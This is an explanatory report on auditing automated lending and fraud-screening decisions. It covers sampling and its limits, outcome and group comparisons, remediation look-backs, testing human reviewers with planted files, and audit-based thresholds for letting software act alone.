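Almost any error looks unique when described in enough detail. But each case in the sample represents about 238 of the 95,000 decisions, and the other 237 may contain errors with equally unusual explanations. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which monitors audit firms, has seen firms fail to extrapolate the errors they find in samples. The OCC warns that seemingly isolated errors may have a common cause, such as a weak control.

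ISA 530 allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after additional work has given her a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population. The server failure might qualify if the logs show that it affected 40 decisions and the lender has checked them all. The auditor could then leave this error out of the projection and add the actual errors among the 40 to the projected total. The employee's promise to be more careful isn't enough to make the typing mistake an anomaly.

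### Files that are complete but wrong

Sampling risk is the risk that the cases in a sample happen to differ from the rest. Non-sampling risk covers everything else that can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books. Even if she writes to every one of them, she may not discover a debt that the company never recorded.

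A sample drawn from the invented lender's decision log would also miss people who never became applicants. If the lender's website wrongly turns away everyone with a foreign phone number before they can submit the form, the log has no record of them, and the auditor could re-perform all 100,000 decisions without noticing the error. She would have to sample from the website's visitor records instead.

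Forged documents are a more common problem. If an auditor re-performs a decision using the same forged payslip the software used, she will approve the loan too, and the lender will count the decision as correct. She should therefore confirm the important facts with someone other than the applicant, for example by phoning the employer on a number she has looked up herself. This takes longer than the 15 minutes per case the invented lender has allowed. If it doubles the time, the lender can re-perform only 200 cases in 100 hours, and a clean sample would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.5% instead of 0.75%. A lender with a fraud problem is probably still better off with the smaller sample, because without the calls the auditor can't detect the errors that matter most.

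### Results that arrive after the process has changed

A sample describes only the period it comes from. Fannie Mae gives lenders 90 days to complete their reviews, so the results for May's loans may not arrive until August. If a lender replaced its software in June, the August error rate applies to software it no longer uses. The lender can still use those results to help customers harmed by the old software's errors, but the results aren't evidence that the new software is reliable.

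In one of the OCC's examples, a bank changed its appraisal controls six months ago. The examiners draw only from loans made since then, because older loans can't be used to test the new controls. A lender can do the same by recording which version of the software made each decision and starting a new sample with each version. It can also draw cases every week, so the auditor doesn't have to wait until the end of the month.

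Weekly results come sooner but give a less precise estimate. If the lender re-performs 100 unflagged cases in the first week after the change and finds no errors, the error rate could still be 3%, more than three times the earlier rate. The lender would quickly detect a disastrous update this way, but might take months to detect a modest deterioration. Lenders that change their software every few weeks may never have enough cases from one version to estimate its error rate well, which is a good reason to make fewer changes or test them more thoroughly beforehand.

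### Software that tests every transaction

Auditors sampled records because they couldn't read them all. Software can now test all of a company's transactions overnight, so some people conclude that sampling is obsolete.

For some errors, a sample is unnecessary because software can check every case. Suppose the invented lender wants to know how often the income in its system differs from the figure on the payslip. If software can read payslips reliably, it can compare all 100,000 pairs. The result has no sampling error and identifies every affected applicant, which a sample of 400 could not do.

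But the software runs only the tests that someone has programmed. If it finds 1,500 mismatches, a person still has to find out how many led to wrong decisions. Re-performing all 1,500 decisions would take 375 hours, so the lender may want to re-perform only a random sample of them. The other 98,500 decisions passed only one test and may still be wrong for reasons it doesn't cover. For example, an applicant who invents an income and forges a matching payslip will pass.

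The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the ISAs, similarly says in its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) that auditors who run automated tests on a whole population may investigate a representative sample of the exceptions. They still need sufficient evidence about the items that passed and must allow for undetected misstatements. They also shouldn't adjust a test just to reduce their workload or to get the same number of exceptions as last year. This advice is meant to prevent changes like the one Bank of America made to its risk weights in 2021.

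The FRC found that sampling was still prevalent at the seven firms despite their data analytics tools. Partly because of new technology, the IAASB is revising its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, but not ISA 530, its standard on sampling. *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

A lender could go further and have a second AI model re-perform every decision from the documents. This would be far more useful than comparing two fields, and reviewers could usefully examine the cases where the models disagree. But it would not show how often both models are wrong about the same case. If both were trained on the same past loans, they may well accept the same forged payslips. To measure this, the lender would need a person to re-perform a random sample of the decisions on which the models agree.

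## Judging a process from its totals

An auditor who re-performs a decision applies the lender's own rules. If one of those rules is bad, she reaches the same bad result as the software and records no error. Process review can catch the fault because it compares thousands of decisions.

Totals can also reveal changes too small to notice in any single file. Suppose a software update slightly lowers every applicant's score at the invented lender, and the refusal rate rises from 30% to 31.5%. Someone who reads one of the additional refusals sees a score just below the cutoff, as in many refusals before the update. But with 100,000 decisions a month, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than 0.4 percentage points from one month to the next, so a manager who sees the totals has good reason to look for a cause.

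### Two workers with the same pay

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of income. Its software counts the lowest monthly pay of the last three months as income, to allow for irregular earnings.

A warehouse worker earns €600 a week, or €31,200 a year, and would owe €1,000 a month. Most months have four paydays, though some have five, and the software records four weeks' pay, €2,400, as her monthly income. This gives her a debt ratio of 41.7%, and the software rejects her application. An office worker with the same annual pay and debts is paid in 12 instalments of €2,600, so his ratio is 38.5% and he passes.

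Her refusal looks defensible because the bank statement shows €2,400, the calculation is correct, and a cautious lender might well choose that rule. An auditor would confirm it, so refusals like hers aren't among the lender's 2,000 wrong decisions.

An analyst then compares refusal rates by how often applicants are paid. The lender refuses 29.9% of applicants paid monthly and 40.5% of those paid weekly. This difference proves little, since applicants paid weekly may simply have more debt. She recalculates everyone's ratio from annual pay and compares applicants with similar ratios.

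| Debt payments as a share of annual pay | Applicants with monthly pay | Share refused | Applicants with weekly pay | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% | 45,000 | 15% | 7,000 | 15% |
| 37% to 40% | 4,800 | 20% | 800 | 100% |
| Above 40% | 10,200 | 100% | 2,200 | 100% |
| All | 60,000 | 29.9% | 10,000 | 40.5% |

The two groups' refusal rates differ only in the second row. If the lender had refused 20% of the weekly-paid applicants there, it would have refused 640 fewer people, and the group's overall refusal rate would have been 34.1%. The rule therefore explains about 6 of the 11 percentage points between the groups. The rest arises because a larger share of weekly-paid applicants have debts above the limit.

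The analyst had to choose carefully what to hold constant. If she had matched applicants on the debt ratio in the lender's system, the groups would have looked almost the same, because that ratio already contains the fault. She also had to consider how many comparisons she made. If she divided the applicants in 100 different ways, about five would show a "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level, even if there were no real differences, so she should check any surprising difference against another month's data.

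### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, as ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports. One of the models used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

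In a single file, a college's default rate looks like ordinary credit information. A reviewer can see its effect on Black and Hispanic applicants only by comparing outcomes across groups, which Earnest allegedly never did. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI based fair lending violations* adds that Earnest's processes for overriding the models allegedly lacked oversight. No court ruled on these allegations.

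Earnest also had "knockout rules", including one that refused applicants based on their immigration status. Anyone who read that rule could have questioned it without seeing any totals, which is why process review includes reading the rules.

Federal law now gives US lenders less reason to make such comparisons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral rule with a discriminatory effect. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that this liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept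 the Bureau's reading. Lenders also have a commercial reason to keep comparing groups, because the weekly-pay rule turns away people who would probably have repaid.

The comparison is harder when the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group. US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race except for home loans, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates misclassify some people, which can make a real difference between groups look smaller.

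### Approvals, defaults and overrides

A change in the approval rate can come from the software, the applicants or the economy. In an earlier example, refusals of applicants under 25 rose from 30% to 45% after an update. To find out why, the lender can run April's applications through March's software. If the old version would have refused 30% of the applicants under 25, the update caused the rise. This doesn't show which version is better, because the old one may have approved too many applicants.

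Default rates show how the approved loans turned out, but growth in lending can make them misleadingly low. Suppose a lender's outstanding loans double in a year from €100 million to €200 million, and €4 million is now past due. Dividing by today's total gives a rate of 2%, but most of the new loans are too recent to have gone bad. To account for this, the OCC describes a "lagged analysis", which divides today's overdue balance by the total from six or 12 months earlier. With a 12-month lag, the rate is 4%.

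A lender should calculate override rates separately for each direction. The OCC divides high-side overrides by the number of applicants who reached the cutoff, and low-side overrides by the number who fell short. Suppose 7,000 applicants reach a bank's cutoff and officers refuse 140 of them, while 3,000 fall short and officers approve 150. The rates are 2% and 5%. A combined rate of 2.9% would not show that officers are more than twice as likely to overrule a refusal as an approval.

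Rates for individual officers are informative if the bank assigns files at random. If one officer approves 12% of the applicants below the cutoff and her colleagues approve 4%, she is more lenient. To find out whether she is right to be, the bank can compare defaults on her override loans with defaults on loans just above the cutoff. It can't do the same for an officer who refuses too many good applicants, because those applicants never got a loan.

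### Inputs, complaints and reports from outside

Defaults take months or years to appear, but a change in the data can show up the same day. If the share of applications with an income of zero rises from 1% to 3% overnight, the software has probably started misreading a common type of payslip. The change may also be real, for instance after a large local employer closes. A process can also be faulty while its inputs stay stable. Under the weekly-pay rule, average income would look normal for years because the fault was there from the start.

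Complaints can point to a fault that no measure covers. The OCC expects banks to monitor them for signs of weak policies and possible violations of law. The number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain, so a new online form may double it even if the lending hasn't changed. A lender should at least calculate complaints per decision for each product.

The share of appeals that succeed is harder to interpret. If it falls from 12% to 6%, the software may be making fewer mistakes, the appeal reviewers may have become stricter, or publicity about one appeal may have prompted many hopeless ones. The reasons for successful appeals are more useful than the rate. Ten successful appeals from people paid weekly would give the analyst good reason to compare that group with everyone else.

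A lender can also record who discovered each fault. If 20 faults came to light last year and customers, journalists or regulators reported 12 of them first, the lender's own monitoring is missing a lot. Staff could lower that share by logging trivial faults they had found themselves, so the lender should also weight faults by the harm they did. Outsiders can report only what they notice. The warehouse worker, for example, knows that the lender refused her, but not that it approved an office worker with the same pay.

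### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines data from the online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, so the data contain no repayment record for 86% of the applications.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, as an extreme example from Mansouri, adapted here to loans, shows. A lender knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those defaulted. One model predicts that nobody defaults and another that everybody does, so each is wrong for half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the two error rates are reversed,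 but the lender's records are the same.

Lenders often judge a model only by the applicants they approved. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) warns that this can mislead, because lenders don't approve loans at random. The problem also affects training, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse on the whole population.

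Another approach is reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that give some approved borrowers more weight or extrapolate from them to the refused applicants. But an officer may have refused someone for a good reason that the data don't contain. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik (2004) tested the assumption behind such corrections and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

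It's better to find real outcomes where possible. *How Costly is Noise?* follows the credit reports of both approved and rejected mortgage applicants, and uses defaults on their other debts to estimate how risky the mortgage would have been. This is informative, although someone can keep up with a credit card and still fail to pay a mortgage. A lender that assigns files to its officers at random can also compare lenient officers with strict ones. The outcomes of the extra loans that lenient officers make suggest what would have happened to some of the applicants the strict officers refused.

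The most direct method is to approve a random share of applicants just below the cutoff. Suppose the invented lender makes 200 such loans of €5,000 each, 15% of them default, and the lender loses 60% of the amount each time. The experiment costs €90,000 before interest. That's reasonable if the lender has been refusing thousands of similar applicants every month without knowing whether it should. It shouldn't extend the experiment to people who clearly can't afford a loan, because a default would hurt them as well as the lender.

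When none of this is possible, a lender can at least calculate how wrong it might be. Mansouri does this by assuming a limit on how much the odds of default differ between approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data. Suppose 10% of approved borrowers with a certain profile default, and the lender assumes that the odds for refused applicants with that profile differ by at most a factor of three. Then between 3.6% and 25% of the refused applicants would have defaulted if approved. The lender has to justify the factor of three with knowledge from outside its records. The method also needs some approved borrowers with each profile, so it doesn't work for profiles that the software always refuses.

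Mansouri also studied which missing outcomes are most worth recovering. In experiments that hid the outcomes of loans whose repayment was known, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Recovering the most informative 16% removed a median of 61%.

### Guidance for US banks

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the main US text on checking such models until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve wrote the new text with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other texts the agencies withdrew at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

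The new guidance recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, which it calls outcomes analysis. It also recommends monitoring the model after launch, since products, clients, data and markets change. Banks should consider models together as well as one by one, because several may rely on the same data. At the invented lender, the faulty income figure might also affect interest rates and credit limits.

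It also keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", that the people who question a model need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed. Influence is easy to neglect, but an analyst who finds the weekly-pay fault has achieved little if the manager responsible for the rule can ignore her.

The guidance has large gaps for process review. It doesn't cover fixed rules without a statistical or economic theory behind them, so the weekly-pay rule would probably fall outside it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining how banks use AI, but Newsroom America describes it as a resource for examiners rather than a set of new expectations.

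### From a finding to a remedy

Once the analyst finds the weekly-pay fault, the lender should first stop it from doing more harm. It can send the affected applications to a person until it corrects the rule to use annual pay divided by 12.

The lender also needs to find out why the fault occurred. If the team that wrote the rule tested it only on people with monthly salaries, the lender should test the team's other rules on people who are paid weekly too. If it corrects only this rule, it may later find the same mistake in its credit card rule.

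The lender then carries out a look-back, a search of past decisions for other people affected. If the rule has been in place for 14 months, the lender can list every weekly-paid applicant it refused in that time with a recorded debt ratio between 40% and 43.3%. If each month was typical, the list would contain 11,200 people. The corrected software would probably still refuse about 2,240 of them, leaving about 8,960 who were affected.

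The search must also cover people the analyst wasn't looking for. Someone paid every two weeks has two or three paydays every month, so the rule understates her income by the same 8%. Other applicants may have received a loan that was too small. A person should redo a random sample of the cases the query returned and of those it didn't, because the query could be wrong too. The lender can reach only the people whose records it still has. In the US, it must generally keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision.

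Compensation is the hardest step. The lender can offer each person a new decision, but it shouldn't simply grant the old loan, because their debts may have grown since. Someone who borrowed €5,000 elsewhere for a year at 19% instead of 9% paid up to €500 more in interest, which the lender can refund. It's much harder to value a job that someone lost because they couldn't buy a car. If the lender demands proof of every loss, many people will get nothing, so a modest flat payment with the option to claim more seems fairer.

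A month later the analyst should repeat the original comparison. The refusal rate for weekly-paid applicants in the second row should have fallen from 100% to about 20%. The OCC also recommends that credit risk reviewers keep a schedule of open and resolved issues and hold managers to their deadlines.

US banks may have to start more of these searches themselves. In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that limit "supervisory lookbacks" (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

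### When the totals look normal

**Averages can hide a problem in a small group.** Suppose the lender receives 300 applications a month for motorcycle loans. An update makes its software treat every missing valuation as zero, and approvals for these loans fall from 70% to 4%. The overall approval rate falls by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The lender would notice the problem immediately if it listed approval rates by product. But if it divided applicants by product, region, age and pay frequency together, most groups would be too small for it to tell a fault from chance.

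A measure also becomes less informative once people have a reason to influence it. If a manager earns a bonus for keeping overrides below 3%, officers may stop correcting mistakes. They may also edit an applicant's income until the software gives the answer they want, which the log won't record as an override. Targets for equal treatment can have the same problem. The lender could close the gap in approval rates between applicants paid weekly and monthly by refusing more office workers, without giving the warehouse worker a loan.

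A dashboard can also look reassuring because the check behind it has failed. Suppose the software stops comparing payslips with stated incomes for applications made by phone. Mismatches fall by a third, the review queue gets shorter, and the manager may think applicants have become more honest. Bank of America's Event Processor similarly kept cases from investigators, so statistics on the cases they did receive couldn't show the problem. A lender should therefore record how many cases each check examined as well as how many it flagged. Here, the number examined would also have fallen by a third.

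### What is lost when nobody reads the files

The analyst could compare weekly and monthly pay only because the lender had recorded how often each applicant was paid. Without that field, someone would have had to notice the problem in an individual file, perhaps because the warehouse worker appealed and pointed out that a salaried colleague with the same annual pay had been approved.

People also need experience with files to interpret a difference. An analyst who has read a few hundred weekly payslips knows that some months have five paydays. A manager who has seen only charts may conclude from refusal rates of 29.9% and 40.5% that people with weekly pay are worse risks. As a lender automates more of its decisions, fewer of its staff will have the experience to correct this mistake.

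A lender can preserve some of this knowledge by having everyone who interprets the totals read 20 randomly drawn files a month, including approvals and refusals. This takes each person about two hours. Twenty files are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they are enough to remind people what the fields mean and which facts the form doesn't record.

Some faults affect so few people that totals will never reveal them. The monthly report would count the man with the severance agreement as a refused applicant without income, and if he never defaulted or complained, no other measure would include him. Only someone who read his documents could discover that the application form had no place for severance pay.

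## Testing the reviewers and dividing their hours

A reviewer who reads the man's severance agreement may still confirm the refusal. The example assumes that the invented lender's reviewers catch half of the errors they see and wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions. A real lender has to measure both rates before it can sensibly divide its 600 hours, because an hour of reading can do a lot of good with some reviewers and harm with others.

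### What a reviewer can do with a file

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that firms record four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was correct, or escalates a case she can't resolve. The paper covers software that reads invoices and bank statements, and it is theoretical, with no data on actual reviewers. But the outcomes fit loan decisions equally well, provided the lender also counts the correct decisions that the reviewer left alone.

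Suppose one reviewer reads 500 flagged files, of which 120 are wrong.

| | Software was wrong (120) | Software was right (380) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the decision | 55 | 12 |
| Reviewer confirmed it | 50 | 350 |
| Reviewer escalated it | 15 | 18 |

The reviewer's wrongful override rate is 12 out of 380, or 3.2%. Her catch rate is 46% if escalated errors count as not caught, and 52% if the lender leaves them out. Leaving them out would let her raise her catch rate by escalating every difficult case. The lender should therefore count escalated errors as not caught, report her escalations separately and check how the escalated cases ended.

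The lender's log contains only the row totals. It shows that she changed 67 decisions, confirmed 400 and escalated 33, but not which of these she got right. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on auditing AI, says firms should log each override and the reasons for it. Someone still has to find out the right answer in each case.

### Planting cases with known answers

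The lender can test reviewers by adding files to the queue whose right answer it already knows. At many airports, software similarly inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the security officer notices it. A lender could use past applications with new names and dates. It should plant correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

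A few planted files give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be between 27% and 73%. If the four reviewers together catch 100 of 200, the range for the team is 43% to 57%, and reading those 200 files takes 20 hours. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which reports two studies of the airport method, recommends pooling data for the same reason. It also recommends a large library of test items representative of the real ones. A reviewer might catch every planted arithmetic error and miss every forged payslip, so a lender that plants only arithmetic errors will overrate her.

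Reviewers may also recognise the tests. A planted applicant may have a phone number nobody answers, or a credit history only a few days old. Airport officers similarly find a planted weapon more easily when it fits badly with the other items in the bag. A reviewer who can spot the tests may read those files carefully and rush through the rest. To check for this, the lender can compare her catch rate on planted errors with her catch rate on real errors that a second person found later.

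Planting test errors makes errors more common in the queue, even if the planted ones look exactly like real ones. If the lender adds 50 planted errors to 1,000 random unflagged files, which contain about 8 real ones, errors become nearly seven times as common. People find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in a queue without tests. This hardly matters in the flagged queue, because 24% of those files are already wrong.

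The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. A lender could do this by varying the software's recommendation. Suppose it takes 100 files that it should refuse and gives each to two reviewers, showing one "refuse" and the other "approve". If the reviewers refuse 95 files when shown "refuse" and only 50 when shown "approve", the recommendation changed the result in 45 cases. This measures automation bias directly, which a simple catch rate can't do.

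Reviewers should know that the lender tests them with planted files, but not when. The lender also needs a reliable way to remove these files before they have any effect, or it may pay out a loan to a fictitious applicant.

### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing what the first reviewer did. The cases are real, so nobody can recognise them as tests. The lender should draw one sample from the decisions that reviewers changed and another from those they confirmed.

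At the invented lender, reviewers change 714 flagged decisions and confirm 4,286. Suppose the second reader spends 25 hours re-performing 50 of each and finds that 42 of the changes were right and 7 of the confirmations were wrong. Scaled to all the flagged decisions, this means reviewers corrected about 600 errors and accepted about 600, so the estimated catch rate is 50%. The estimate is rough, because 7 wrong confirmations in 50 are compatible with a true share from 6% to 27%, and that range alone would put the catch rate between about 34% and 71%.

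Agreement between the two readers is a poor substitute for this calculation. Two people who each overrode a random 14% of the files would agree on 76% of them, and two who confirmed everything would always agree.

The more serious problem is that both reviewers may make the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 1,000 flagged files, which contain 240 errors. Each catches 120, and 90 of these are the same. Because the second reviewer found 90 of the first one's 120, the lender might conclude that she finds about 75% of errors and that there are about 160 errors in total. This reasoning works only if every error is equally easy to find. If 80 of the 240 are forgeries that neither reviewer could detect, the lender can get these same figures and believe that its reviewers catch 75% of errors when they catch 50%.

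As with second approvers, adding a reviewer who has different evidence helps more than adding one who has the same evidence. When two reviewers disagree, Lonkar would have a third person settle the answer, but keep both original answers and record why they differed. One reviewer may have made a mistake, the evidence may be ambiguous, the lender's rules may be unclear, or the applicant's documents may contradict each other. If half of the disagreements come from unclear rules, retraining the reviewers won't help much. Some files have no single right answer, and the lender should mark these as ambiguous rather than count either reviewer as wrong.

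### Waiting to see what happens

Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that every reader made. If a borrower never makes a payment and turns out not to exist, the lender learns that the software, the reviewer and the second reader all accepted a forged payslip.

A lender never sees outcomes for the applicants it refused, so judging reviewers by defaults favours cautious ones. Suppose one reviewer approves 200 applicants against the software's advice and 30 of them default. A colleague who never overrides a refusal has no such defaults on her record, though she may have turned away 170 people who would have repaid.

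Chance also affects default counts. If 10% of such loans default on average, a reviewer with 50 of them could easily have from 1 to 9 defaults without being better or worse than her colleagues. Defaults also come too late to correct a bad habit. In card fraud, outcomes are a much better test of the analyst who released a payment, because the cardholder can confirm within a day whether it was hers.

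### Which files are worth an analyst's time

Once the lender has estimates of its reviewers' error rates, it can work out which files they should read. Lonkar derives a simple rule, which adds the cost of review to the break-even condition. Let *q* be the chance that the software is right, *r* the chance that the decision is wrong after review, *m* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Accepting the software's decision costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, and reviewing it costs *m* + *r* × *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

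*q* < 1 − *r* − *m* / *L*

Suppose reading a file costs €4, a wrong decision costs €200, and the software gets 76% of the flagged decisions right. After review, 14.3% are wrong, including errors that reviewers missed and errors they introduced. The flagged files are worth reading if the software's accuracy on them is below 1 − 0.143 − 4/200, or 83.7%, which it is. If a wrong decision costs only €20, the limit falls to 65.7% and the files are no longer worth reading.

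The software is right on 99.2% of the unflagged files, above the 94.6% limit, so by this calculation nobody should read them. But the calculation includes only the decision under review, not what the lender might learn from it.

### Three ways to spend 600 hours

With 600 hours of review time, the lender could have its reviewers glance at all 100,000 decisions for 21.6 seconds each. It could instead have them read the 5,000 flagged files in 500 hours and use the remaining 100 hours for 1,000 more readings. A third option is to have them read the flagged files and re-perform 400 unflagged decisions drawn at random.

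The comparison assumes that reviewers who read a case in full catch 50% of errors and wrongly change 3% of correct decisions, as before, and that reviewers who spend 21.6 seconds on a case catch 10% and wrongly change 0.5%. The 1,000 extra readings can come from a random draw or from the cases that scored just below the threshold, where 8% are assumed to be wrong. The comparison also assumes that an auditor who re-performs a decision recognises every error and introduces none.

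| Allocation | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All 100,000 for 21.6 seconds each | 200 | 490 | 2,290 |
| 5,000 flags and 1,000 random readings | 604 | 144 | 1,540 |
| 5,000 flags and 1,000 readings just below the threshold | 640 | 142 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 flags and 400 audits | 603 | 114 | 1,511 |

Reviewing every file is the worst option and makes the lender's decisions worse than no review at all. The other options differ very little, because the 500 hours spent on flagged files account for nearly all the improvement. If the lender cared only about this month, its best option would be to review files just below the threshold, by a margin of 9 decisions.

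Suppose a single fault, such as software misreading the payslips of one large employer, causes 500 of the 800 unflagged errors. Each random draw from the 95,000 unflagged decisions has a 0.53% chance of picking one of those 500, so 400 audits have about an 88% chance of including at least one and about a 62% chance of including at least two. One misread payslip could look like an isolated mistake, but two from the same employer give the auditor good reason to search for more.

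If the lender then corrects the fault, its software makes 500 fewer errors every month, slightly more than the 486 prevented by all the work on flagged files. The correction takes no further reviewer time. If the lender keeps auditing 400 cases a month, recognises the fault after finding two instances, and corrects it before the next month begins, it avoids about 2,270 wrong decisions on average over six months, compared with about 75 from the readings just below the threshold.

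### When the ranking changes

The audits correct more errors than the extra readings because they can reveal the common fault. If the 800 errors had 800 different causes, the audits would correct about 3 a month, slightly fewer than the extra readings, though they would also give the lender a useful estimate of its error rate. If the common fault caused 50 errors a month instead of 500, 400 audits would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Finding the fault is also less useful if the lender can't correct it, for instance because a supplier controls the software, or if it plans to replace the software next month.

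A thousand random readings could find more instances of the fault than 400 audits, but only if reviewers catch more than 40% of such errors, which the lender can test with planted cases. If they catch half, they have a 93% chance of finding the fault at least once and a 74% chance of finding it at least twice. But they also wrongly change about 30 correct decisions, so someone has to find the two or three useful overrides among 34. Reviewers probably catch fewer than half when they can see the software's recommendation and fewer than 1 file in 100 is wrong. If they catch a tenth, the chances fall to 41% and 10%.

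Reviewing files just below the threshold may miss the fault. If a misread payslip produces an ordinary income, the affected files will score too low for the reviewers ever to see them.

If reviewers spent 21.6 seconds on every file and wrongly changed only 0.1% of correct decisions, they would have to catch 29% of errors to match the results of reviewing only flagged files. They might do so if the errors were obvious, such as a €50,000 loan to someone who asked for €5,000, but software can compare those two amounts much faster.

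The lender can't choose how many hours appeals take. If they take 165, as in the earlier example, 435 are left, enough to read the 3,350 flagged files with the highest scores and still do 400 audits. If the lender spends 20 of the 100 audit hours testing reviewers with planted cases, it can do only 320 audits. The chance that these include at least one case with the fault falls to 82%, and the chance that they include at least two falls to 50%. That is a large reduction to accept every month, so it might be better to run the tests each quarter.

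### Deng's test for leaving payments to software

The three allocations take the threshold as given. In the framework that Deng proposes for fraud teams, the audits decide how much the software may handle alone. The procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

1. Two thresholds divide the fraud scores into an approve, a review and a block region. The bank sets a limit on errors for each automatic action, such as 2% fraud among approved payments and 5% legitimate payments among blocked ones.
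2. The bank audits every payment with the same known probability, such as 10%. An audit adds to the analysts' work only if the software would have handled the payment alone.
3. Each audit result counts only once it has arrived. With a delay of three days, today's decision can't use yesterday's audits.
4. For each possible threshold, the bank counts the audits and errors in a period that it chose beforehand, and calculates how high the error rate could plausibly be. It adds an allowance for how much the risk may have risen since those audits.
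5. The software may handle a region alone only if this total is within the limit. The bank picks the largest regions that pass. If the approve and block regions overlap, it switches off automatic blocking.
6. Everything else goes to analysts, and the bank counts these reviews and the extra audits as one workload.

On one day in Deng's data on online payments, the bank would have had 6,643 audit results from the candidate approve region, on average 15 days old. They included 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28% with an upper bound of 1.906%. With no allowance for change, this bound was below the 2% limit, so the region passed. The software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and analysts received the other 490 plus 308 audits. Later, 1.48% of the approved payments turned out to be fraudulent.

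The margin in this example was tiny. If the fraud rate in that region could have risen by 0.007 percentage points a day, 15 days of change would have pushed the total above 2%, and the bank would have had to choose a smaller region.

### Why old audits can't prove that today is safe

Deng proves that no procedure can avoid an assumption about change. Suppose two banks have identical payments, scores and audit results up to this morning. Every payment the software approves today is genuine at the first bank but fraudulent at the second, where a gang has learned overnight how to get low scores. Today's outcomes aren't known yet, so both banks have the same data, and any procedure that relies on it will give both the same answer. If it certifies today's approvals as safe, it is completely wrong about the second bank.

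Even in a less extreme example, a bank has to rule out some changes before its past audits can support any claim about today. Deng has the bank do this by declaring a limit on how fast the error rate could rise. The bank can't work out this limit from the scores, because the gang's payments have ordinary scores, and it has to declare the limit before it sees the errors in the audits.

A wrong declaration can lead to more false approvals or make safe regions harder to approve. In simulations where the true risk was slightly above the limit, a correct allowance led to false approval of the region in at most 4% of cases, compared with up to 61% when the allowance was half as large as it should have been. An allowance that was 50% too large almost eliminated false approvals, but it also cut the chance of approving a safe region from 29.5% to 1.2%.

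### Automation rates and workloads

Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets, first with the assumption that risk doesn't change at all.

| Dataset | Share audited | Handled by software | Total reviews, as a share of all transactions | Handled by software if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments, in days | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
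| ULB-Worldline, card payments, in hours | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions, in time steps | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automation rate and the analysts' workload add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated decisions. For the online payments, analysts review the 15.6% of transactions sent to them and audit a tenth of the other 84.4%, which adds 8.4% and brings their workload to 24% of all transactions. A manager who planned only for the 15.6% would hire far too few people.

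The workload also varies from hour to hour. For the card payments, it averaged 46.0%, but in at least one hour in 20 the analysts had to review everything. A bank that staffs for the average will fall behind in those hours.

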